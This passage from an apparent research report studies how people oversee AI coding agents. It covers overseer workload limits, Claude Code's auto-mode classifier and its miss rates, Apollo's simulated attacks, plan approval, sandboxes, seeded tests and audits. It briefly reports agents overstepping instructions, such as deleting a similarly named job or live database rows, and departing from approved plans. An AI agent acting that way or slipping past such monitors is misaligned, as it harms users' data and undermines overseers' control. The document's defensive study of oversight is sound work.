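The state didn't choose the hospitals at random, so the ones it chose could have improved for other reasons. Still, this is the strongest evidence here that a legal limit on workload can improve results. The ratios preserved the gain because hospitals couldn't respond by giving each nurse more patients.

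The evidence is less clear from California, the first American state to set minimum nurse ratios for general hospitals. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) found that understaffed hospitals hired more nurses, but found no resulting improvement in failure to rescue or in bedsores. A ratio can therefore change staffing without measurably changing what the staff catch.

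### Fewer offenders per probation officer

Probation officers supervise people who live at home instead of in prison, and their work is closer to an overseer's than nursing is. A large American experiment tested what happens when officers have smaller caseloads and can watch each person more closely.

Petersilia and Turner (1993), in *Intensive Probation and Parole*, evaluated 14 programmes in nine states, which assigned about 2,000 offenders at random to intensive or ordinary supervision. Officers in the intensive programmes had smaller caseloads and made more visits and drug tests. After a year, 37% of the closely supervised group had been arrested, against 33% of the others, so closer supervision hadn't reduced crime as measured by arrests. But officers recorded technical violations, such as missing an appointment or failing a drug test, for 65% of the closely supervised group and 38%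 of the others.

Close supervision may have prevented some crimes while also leading police to detect more of the rest, which would hide the benefit. The simpler explanation is that the officers spent their extra time on what was easiest to find, such as missed appointments, which show up in the diary, rather than planned burglaries.

If overseers behave the same way, a lighter load will lead them to reject more commands that look odd but are harmless, without stopping many more dangerous ones. They will look more vigilant on record. This is an inference from a very different job, but it means that a rise in rejections after an organisation hires more overseers wouldn't be enough to show that the hiring worked.

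Smaller caseloads have produced better results when officers also changed how they worked. Jalbert and Rhodes (2012), in *Reduced caseloads improve probation outcomes*, studied officers in Oklahoma City who were trained to match supervision and treatment to each offender's risks and needs. Reoffending was roughly 30% lower among clients of officers with about 54 cases than among clients of officers with about 106. The result is for smaller caseloads combined with this training, so it doesn't show that halving the caseload would help officers who kept working as before.

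An experiment in Philadelphia tested larger caseloads instead. *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders* (Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues, 2010) reported on 1,559 people whom a forecasting model had classed as unlikely to commit serious crimes. They were randomly assigned to either ordinary supervision or far less frequent appointments with an officer who had around 400 clients. Reoffending over the following year didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

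A uniform limit on caseloads would have ruled out the Philadelphia arrangement and taken officers away from riskier people. A uniform limit on agents could misdirect attention in the same way. Ten agents that tidy help pages may need less attention than one with access to payments, as long as someone can tell the two kinds apart in advance.

### One person and many machines

Regulators and companies already set limits on how many machines one person may run, and the numbers range from one to more than 40.

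American rules for small drones are the strictest, barring anyone from flying, or acting as the responsible pilot for, more than one drone at a time (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The Federal Aviation Administration can waive the rule, as Tempest Droneworx, a company working on drone traffic control, notes in a paper for the agency.

A proposed rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would limit how many drones a company can fly at once. According to DroneLife (2025), a company with a permit could fly up to 100 for package delivery, or 25 for farming or surveying. Because these limits apply to the company, 100 drones could mean ten people with ten each or far fewer people with far more. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) explains that the proposal deals separately with limits for flight coordinators, the staff who oversee the flights.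 Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

One person has supervised 100 robots outside a laboratory. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams and colleagues (2023) measured the workload of a "swarm commander" who directed ground and aerial robots at a US Army urban training site. The commander completed the missions, but the workload estimates often exceeded the overload threshold. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate that delivery drones make business sense only if one person is responsible for very large numbers of them, and called the research a first step towards the data needed for that.

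The commander managed 100 robots by giving orders to groups of them rather than approving each robot's next move. Completing a mission also doesn't show how many robots went wrong unnoticed. Hunt and colleagues point out that a universal limit is impractical because the number of robots a person can manage varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

Driverless cars provide the most recent commercial figures. In February and March 2026, Aurora and six other companies answered questions from the US senator Edward Markey about the remote staff who help their vehicles when the software is unsure what to do. Waymo, which runs the largest service, had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person.

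The ratio may make the job sound harder than it is. It counts cars in the depot as well as those on the road, and remote staff don't watch any particular car. When a car sends a question, an available person answers, usually within seconds, and then waits for the next question from any car. Waymo says the software resolves most of these questions before anyone replies.

Waymo's other figures allow a rough estimate of the load. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet made about 400,000 trips a week, so there were around 34 trips for each hour a person worked. If one trip in ten produced a question, each person would get three or four an hour. With the same number of cars per person, three questions per trip would mean about 100 an hour, or one every 35 seconds.

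All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises them for this and notes that no federal standards govern remote assistance. Markey has been a critic of the industry, but the companies' own letters show that they refused. Several called the figures trade secrets.

The senator's report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Federal investigators' findings about that incident show that a human answer can make a machine's decision worse, but they don't establish that the worker was overloaded.

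China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to a commentary published by Human Progress, a website that favours technological optimism. Under the original rule, a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would need about 1,000 operators on duty.

| Machines | Limit or ratio | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, current US rule | 1 per pilot without a waiver | Drones flown at once |
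| Delivery drones, proposed US permit | 100 per company | Drones flown at once |
| Army field exercise | 100 for one commander | Robots in the swarm, directed in groups |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 per person on duty | Cars owned, including idle ones |
| Chinese robotaxis, earlier rule | About 3 per operator | Vehicles on the road |

None of these numbers is a count of decisions, but some of the companies do manage the load itself. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many people to schedule. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are, and if they are stretched it calls in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is like closing the on-ramp when the road is full, which Lipsky's expressway had no way to do. Zoox doesn't say how busy its staff must be before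 it does this.

The companies also limit how long people work, but their limits differ widely. May Mobility's remote staff take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks, three or four days a week. Neither company publishes the evidence behind its choice. If reviewers tire as quickly as some of the earlier figures suggest, the difference could matter as much as the number of vehicles each person oversees.

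### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirements for human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. A coding agent that works on a shop's website would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

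Neither article sets a maximum number of agents, cases or requests per person. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, and an overseer with two seconds per case could hardly oversee effectively, but the text leaves the organisation to judge how much time is enough. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act does require at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This rule doesn't limit how many matches each person checks.

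Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, the duties would not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

Advocates for people who depend on public benefits want agencies to budget for oversight regardless of what the law requires. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that agencies should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. If agencies use one, they argue, they should provide dedicated staff who have the time, training and support to overturn its decisions.

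Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's most useful point is that oversight reduces the savings agencies expect from these systems. Agencies often buy them to save work, but the systems may make millions of decisions, and overseeing that many takes people, time and funds. If an agency budgets for the savings but not the oversight, its staff will have to skim. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also concede that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight suit public benefits or what training overseers need, so their case for more resources is stronger than their guidance on how to spend them.

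### When a limit binds

The Queensland ratio was based on the number of patients, which is hard to manipulate. A hospital can't merge two patients into one, and a nurse, a union or an inspector can count the beds. The number of patients is also a tolerable measure of the work, although patients differ in how much care they need, and a hospital could meet its ratio while cutting the porters and assistants who save nurses time.

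The number of agents is a much worse measure of an overseer's workload than the number of requests. Suppose an employer allows five agents per overseer, each sending 12 requests an hour. The overseer gets 60 requests an hour, which take 45 minutes to review properly. Then the team gives each agent a larger job and lets it start three helpers, which send requests at the same rate. The overseer still officially has five agents but now gets 240 requests an hour, as in the example with 20 agents.

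Counting something else helps, but people can get around each measure in a different way. The responses in the table are inferences from the habits Lipsky described and the behaviour of Claude Code users.

| What the limit counts | How to meet it without better review |
|---|---|
| Agents per person | Give each agent more work, or let it start helpers |
| Requests per hour | Write broad allow-rules, or bundle many actions into one request |
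| Seconds per review | Leave the prompt open while doing something else |
| Share of time spent busy | Approve faster, which makes the overseer look less busy |
| Hours per shift | Fit more requests into each hour |

The measure of busyness is the most troubling, because it can reward the behaviour it is meant to prevent. If a company adds agents whenever its overseers have time to spare, an overseer who skims will get more agents than one who reads carefully. Waymo judges its remote staff on correctness as well as handling time, which gives some protection, but someone has to find out which answers were correct.

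Whether a limit works also depends on whether the people it covers want it. A hired monitor benefits from a limit much as a nurse does, and may report an employer who ignores it. A developer who runs their own agents is more like a driver who wants another lane. They can start a sixth agent without telling anyone, and have good reason to if the first five are waiting.

People are most likely to keep to a limit on decisions when reaching it stops new work, as it is supposed to under Zoox's policy, and when someone other than the person who wants the output counts the decisions. The drawback is then easy to see, because agents sit idle while the queue clears, but the benefit is harder to see because it is mostly mistakes that never happen. Lipsky noticed the same imbalance in pilot programmes that gave public servants small caseloads. Even the successful programmes tended to look too expensive,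 and the pressure to provide the service more cheaply soon returned.

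## Which designs leave people fewer decisions to make, and do they hold up?

A team can reduce the number of decisions each agent sends to a person instead of limiting how many agents that person runs. Software can answer permission prompts for the overseer, or the overseer can approve a whole plan instead of each step. The agent can work where its mistakes are easy to undo, fixed rules can forbid some actions, and unanswered requests can expire instead of going ahead. Each of these designs makes some coping habit unnecessary or less harmful, but overloaded people can develop new habits.

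### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The best-documented automatic reviewer is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default in August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Runs with no person present still started in manual mode.

In the design Anthropic describes, the agent can always read and search files. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

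The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. At the 240 requests an hour in the earlier load example, adding the second stage would cut false alarms from about 20 an hour to about one.

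In exchange, Anthropic's full system missed more dangers than its quick stage alone. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the quick stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or disrupting other people's work. The classifier must also judge whether the user asked for the action. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

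When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval.

Auto mode removes most of the prompts that people were rubber-stamping. It also ignores very broad allow-rules, such as one that permits any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. A person reading a prompt often has little besides the agent's explanation to judge by. The classifier doesn't receive that explanation, so a persuasive but mistaken one can't affect its verdict.

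Other developers have relied more on people for selected actions. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or hand over control so the person can change the details first. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people approve, edit or reject an action. The option to edit could matter a good deal, because correcting a request should take less effort than rejecting it and answering a new version, though this is an inference.

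### Less harm, or different sessions?

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

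Users chose their mode rather than being randomly assigned one, which could explain some of the gap. Anthropic advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. People who follow that advice use manual sessions for the work that can do the most damage, which would make manual approval look worse even if both modes stopped harm equally well.

The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, including 12 with serious harm. If the safety software flags 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions are harmful. These match the published figures, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. Anthropic didn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. The comparison could also make auto mode look less safe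 than it is, because auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do harm. A fair test would assign the mode at random and grade a large random sample of all sessions.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provided firmer evidence on a narrower question, how often the classifier misses attacks. It inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a set of attacks that included some Anthropic had never seen. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't measure the miss rate in daily use.

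### What a person adds behind the software

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so one can calculate what the two checks would achieve together.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

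If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, they would stop 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%. People would have to read everything the classifier let through to catch six more.

The testers refused 5% of the commands the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that were hard for the software were probably harder for people too. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, and the joint rate would have been 90.5%.

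Who makes the final decision matters much more. If a person could lift any block and behaved as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands, leaving only 137 stopped, or 13% of the total. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve one category of commands, which includes sending code or secrets outside. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more than a click.

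The 13% is a pessimistic estimate, though, because the testers saw the dangerous command as one more routine prompt. Someone who receives a blocked action knows that the software has flagged it.

### Would people do better with fewer, harder cases?

In the earlier example, five requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would block about four of each. A person who reviewed only the blocked requests would see about eight instead of 1,000, and about half of them would be dangerous.

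People will probably judge requests better in these conditions. In visual search, they miss far fewer targets when half of the trials contain one than when targets are rare. An overseer with eight requests to judge also has time to open a script and read it. And the user knows what they wanted, while the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. If prompted, the user could immediately say whether they had.

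The little direct evidence is less encouraging. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, filtering out harmless actions raised the share of approval prompts that were for unrequested actions from 39% to 70%, yet people approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than they did without the filter. Those actions, such as buying a $12 insurance policy, were less serious than deleting a database. But in the sabotage study described earlier, more than half of the developers accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning.

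Someone who makes only a few decisions a day may also lose the skill to make them well. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people even when software could handle them.

An experiment could settle the question by giving developers the same coding work and planting one dangerous command in each session. One group would answer every prompt. A second would answer only the prompts the classifier had flagged, including its false alarms. A control group would answer as few prompts as the second group, but ordinary ones without flags. If the control group caught more of the dangerous commands than the people who answered everything, that would show that fewer prompts help on their own. Any further gain in the flagged group would come from the selection of prompts or the warning. The researchers would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because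 people who see a flag might refuse everything.

### What the software lets through

An automatic reviewer is a form of screening in Lipsky's sense. Like the receptionist who turns callers away, it determines what the responsible person hears about. When auto mode allows an action, the overseer gets no prompt. If the 17% miss rate holds, about one in six dangerous actions runs without one.

Overseers will judge the classifier mainly by what it blocks, because they notice when it stops something harmless, but an action it wrongly allowed looks like any other until the damage appears. They may conclude that it is too strict when it is really too lenient. They may also treat whatever it allowed as already checked. Both are inferences, since nobody has yet measured how people's trust in an automatic reviewer changes over time.

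Customers' accounts show that the software is hard to judge by how often it blocks an action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on the developer's website, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were right, or what the classifier missed in the other sessions.

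Willison objects that 11% of dangerous commands still get through. He agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions isn't safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. His objection is fair, because a reviewer can be far better than a distracted person and still not be good enough for a system where one mistake would be a disaster.

Anthropic accepts part of this. It recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on). In an earlier post, it also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. But the testers' results show how careless people can become when they check by hand. The advice also brings back informal triage, because the user has to recognise a high-stakes session and switch modes in time.

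Some users switch between auto mode and manual checks depending on the task. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about running three or four auto mode sessions in parallel but checking by hand when Claude reviews other people's code. An engineer at Gusto verifies every action that affects production. These personal rules are sensible, but they come from customers Anthropic chose to feature.

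The attention that auto mode saves may go into more work instead of better checks, much as Lipsky's extra lanes filled up with extra cars. Anthropic found that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users delivered about 25% more code changes. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, but someone still has to review the extra code.

### Agents that report their own doubts

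An agent can also do some of the sorting itself by reporting how sure it is of its work. The accuracy of these reports can affect the overseer's workload more than how often the agent is right.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers above a chosen confidence level counted as final, and the rest would go to a clinician. The researchers used half of the cases to choose this level and the other half to test it.

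GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. The researchers required strong statistical evidence that each system and its reviewers together were right at least 76% of the time. GPT-5.4 met this target with 147 of the 375 test cases (39.2%) going to a clinician, and Sonnet 5 with 111 (29.6%).

The formula for the combined result shows why:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

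Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. The published figures imply that 83.8% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right, so its reliability was 0.704 × 83.8% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%. Only 78.2% of GPT-5.4's accepted answers were right, and its reliability was 82.8% even though more of its answers were reviewed. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide than GPT-5.4's to which answers were wrong.

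The study used hypothetical clinicians and assumed they would be right 90% of the time however many cases they reviewed, which is doubtful if reviewers tire. GPT-5.4 would still meet the target with reviewers who were right 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 would need only 67.7%. An agent that is bad at flagging its mistakes can therefore create more review work and also require more accurate reviewers.

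The size of the gap depends partly on where the possible confidence cut-offs fall. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, but clinicians had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest usable cut-off was much stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

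Agents that are making a mistake often don't raise any doubt about it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. The sample leaves out any runs that agents rescued by noticing a mistake, but it suggests that an overseer who waits for agents to report problems will miss many.

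### Approving the plan

Plan approval replaces dozens of small decisions with one. Users reject plans much more often than individual actions, which suggests that they take this decision more seriously. In *Waypoint* (2026), 16 participants reviewed coding agents' plans both in an ordinary plan mode and in a tool that let them comment on the plan and edit it. They started 21 rounds of revision in each condition, but made 83 separate interventions with the tool and 54 in plan mode. Fourteen of the 16 also spent more time on the process with the tool. This is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones.

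A check at the start at least comes at a useful time, because in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the mistake happened early, typically 18% of the way through.

However, an agent may not follow the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had reported, and 11.5% involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. Only 1.8% involved an unexpected or needlessly complicated plan. Users may have corrected many bad plans before they led to anything worth reporting, but approving a plan still seems to leave a larger problem unsolved. An overseer who has approved a plan may also feel that the job is done and stop checking the agent, as if it were an inactive case, while it continues to work.

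*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests giving each approval explicit limits. The agent can act within those limits without asking again, but needs to make a separate request for anything beyond them. For example, approval to merge duplicate customer records wouldn't cover deleting the backup. The agent could also get permission only to look at the files first, since it may not know what access a plan requires until it has seen them.

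An approved plan without such limits works like a broad allow-rule. Even with them, a person or software must judge whether each step falls within the plan. If software does this, the overseer again depends on screening.

### Somewhere mistakes can be undone

A sandbox restricts an agent to certain files and connections. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for instance, has no network access by default and can edit only its own workspace. People may still skip their checks, but skipping them does less harm. This fits what users want, since the software practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied cared about being able to undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

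A sandbox also protects as well at the end of a long day as at the start, because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. Willison would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to harmful tools or data than depend on a reviewer to stop them.

However, useful work often requires access that a sandbox blocks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. An overseer who gets tired of making small exceptions has a reason to make a very large one, similar to a broad allow-rule, although no one has measured how often this happens.

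Restoring agents to their state just before a mistake doesn't always fix the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, they judged that the problem lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated the mistake. These runs barely touched outside systems, so the figures leave out the hardest cases, such as payments and emails that stay sent even after the agent's files are restored.

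Someone also has to notice the mistake while they can still reverse it. In the eight-agent example, the team could restore the 300 missing customer records only if it noticed the loss before deleting the old copy.

### Rules without exceptions

Fixed prohibitions block an action every time, without asking anyone. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

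Such a rule removes the temptation to approve a dangerous action under pressure. American welfare departments did something similar when they abolished special grants. But in both cases, people with a good reason for an exception can't get one without changing the rule for everybody.

Many prohibitions look more fixed than they are. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public files in which developers give Claude Code instructions in ordinary language. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in them had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. Claude Code can block a specific command for publishing software, but it has no built-in control for "never put customer secrets in logs", because that requires a judgment about what counts as a secret. Both rules look the same in the file, and nothing shows the developer which one the software will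 enforce.

This isn't a failure rate, because the agent may still follow the other rules and developers can write their own checks. The risk is that overseers stop watching for something because they believe they have made it impossible.

Even an enforced rule may apply to only one action at a time. An agent might have permission to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to anyone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests a display that links an agent's earlier steps to their combined consequence, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge the latest step in isolation. This may improve the decision, but it again requires a person to make one.

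### When nobody answers

Every system that asks for approval needs a rule for what happens if no one answers. In the most automated of Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulations, the system treated no answer as approval. By contrast, Claude Code's auto mode normally returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but if no person is present, it ends the process.

Reid and colleagues propose a similar default for a whole team. The organisation caps each person's review load at the most they can sustain. If requests exceed the cap, the system must slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers.

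The default outcome determines what happens when reviewers are overloaded. For patent examiners the default is to grant, so a shortage of time leads to more patents. If unanswered requests to an overseer lapse or wait, a shortage of time leaves work unfinished. The overseer in the load example would then no longer let requests through by ignoring them.

But a safe default can't stop an overseer from approving everything to get the agents moving again. It may add to the temptation, because idle agents are visible and somebody is usually waiting for their work.

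Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it worse off than if it had finished or never begun. A request to delete old files can safely go unanswered. But before an agent starts a job that is dangerous to interrupt, someone needs to prepare a way to reverse it or make sure a person will be there to answer the agent's requests.

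## Which designs keep the remaining human checks real?

Automatic review and plan approval leave people with fewer decisions, but often more serious ones, such as whether an agent may change a live database. An overseer can still approve these without reading them. An organisation therefore needs ways to find out whether its overseers are really checking and to help them keep checking. Several such methods have been tested in airports, breast screening programmes and flight simulators.

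### Planting known mistakes

Many airports use seeded tests every day. Their software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener whether they spotted it. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023).

Buser analysed four years of data from one airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million of these tests. The airport also sent people through security with prohibited items hidden in their baggage, and screeners caught about 80% of the items. Screeners who did better on the false images were also more likely to catch the smuggled items. This is good evidence that seeded tests measure real detection skill, although screeners caught a larger share of the false images, so their test scores somewhat overstated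 how well they detected real items.

A handful of tests isn't enough to judge one person. Suppose an overseer of AI agents catches three of 20 seeded tests, or 15%. Someone with a true catch rate of 3% would catch three or more about one time in 40, and someone with a true rate of 38% would catch three or fewer about as rarely. The 95% confidence interval for the overseer's true rate is therefore about 3% to 38%. A colleague who catches six of 20 has an interval of about 12% to 54%, so a manager can't tell from these scores which of them is more careful.

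With 15 catches in 100 tests, the interval narrows to between 9% and 24%. If 3% of the 240 hourly requests in the earlier load example were seeded tests, the overseer would see about seven an hour and reach 100 in 14 hours. Reviewing them properly would take about five minutes an hour.

Buser also arrived at about 100 tests per screener by checking how consistently the scores ranked people. With that many tests, the reliability was 0.7, where 1 is a perfectly consistent ranking. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which would take about 170 tests by the same method. A team can get a useful average much sooner by pooling everyone's results.

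As with Anthropic's testers, the score means little without a count of the harmless items refused.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, someone picks past approvals at random and takes as long as necessary to examine each one. Unlike a seeded test, this can find mistakes nobody thought to plant.

Suppose an auditor examines 300 approvals and finds no errors. If 1% of all approvals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true error rate is therefore probably below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases examined gives roughly the same limit. Even a 1% error rate may be too high, because it would mean about 19 mistakes among the 1,920 requests in an eight-hour day.

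A clean audit is also weak evidence that the overseer is catching dangerous requests. In the earlier example, five requests in 1,000 were dangerous. If an overseer caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 0.43% of approvals would be dangerous, and an audit of 300 approvals would find nothing wrong 27% of the time. If the overseer approved every request unread, the audit would still find nothing wrong 22% of the time. The audit measures how many mistakes get through, which depends mostly on how many the agents make. Only a test with a known number of bad requests can measure the share an overseer catches.

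The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half of them, the limit after 300 clean approvals is 2%. Auditors may also lose concentration after reviewing hundreds of harmless approvals, so their sample needs seeded tests too.

Auditing only disagreements, as in the Polish job centres, makes it safer for people to agree. An audit of agents' work should therefore include approvals, actions that an allow-rule let through, and finished work that nobody opened. It can examine a larger share of payments and deletions, as long as some of the sample remains random.

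### When the score becomes the job

An overseer whose pay or reputation depends on how many requests they clear will put clearing requests ahead of checking them carefully. This is an inference from the behavior of people such as Blau's employment counsellors and the patent examiners with quotas. The temptation is probably stronger with permission prompts, because an approval takes one click and mistakes rarely come to light.

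A better target doesn't remove the problem. Under European rules, airport screeners who score below a minimum on the false images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. This rule gives screeners a reason to learn what a false image looks like. Professional screeners judged that 34% of a sample of 600 false images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

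The damage seems small so far. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 screeners search the same images. Screeners found a weapon more easily if it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. Without this clue, the estimated miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Familiarity with the test images may be harder to prevent. Average scores at the airport Buser studied rose over the four years, leaving smaller differences between screeners to measure. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 92 tests at first and 205 by the end. Buser suggests regularly replacing some of the images, for instance 10% a year, so that screeners don't memorise them.

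Seeded requests for AI agents would need the same care. A command to delete everything during a task about button colours tests only whether the overseer notices something absurd. Requests from past incidents would be better tests, because each one fitted its task well enough for somebody to approve it.

### Signs that checking has stopped

Between tests, an organisation can watch for changes in how people review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking review times, disagreements and requests for more information. The table also includes signs from the earlier findings on allow-rules and unopened windows. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so it is better treated as a reason to run a test than as proof of neglect.

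| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Approvals come faster than anyone could read the request | The overseer recognises a familiar command |
| Long, complicated requests take no more time than short ones | The overseer discussed the plan beforehand |
| Rejections dwindle to none | The agents have improved |
| The overseer asks no questions even when the stakes rise | The request already contains the evidence |
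| Allow-rules grow in number or breadth | The work has become routine, or the agent has moved to a sandbox |
| Some agents' work stays unopened | Automated tests cover it, or it can do no harm |

Of these, review time is the easiest to interpret when it is very short. At the average reading speed given earlier, a 40-word request takes about ten seconds to read, so someone who approves it after one second can't have read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence of whether someone read the request, since the prompt may have sat open unread.

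Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. They suggest giving overseers who miss seeded tests a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives them less reason to hide the problem than a pay cut would.

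### A second pair of eyes

Many European breast screening programmes have two specialists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 examinations in which neither reader saw the other's opinion. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader called back another 612 women for tests, 82 of whom were diagnosed with cancer, so about 87% of the additional recalls were false alarms.

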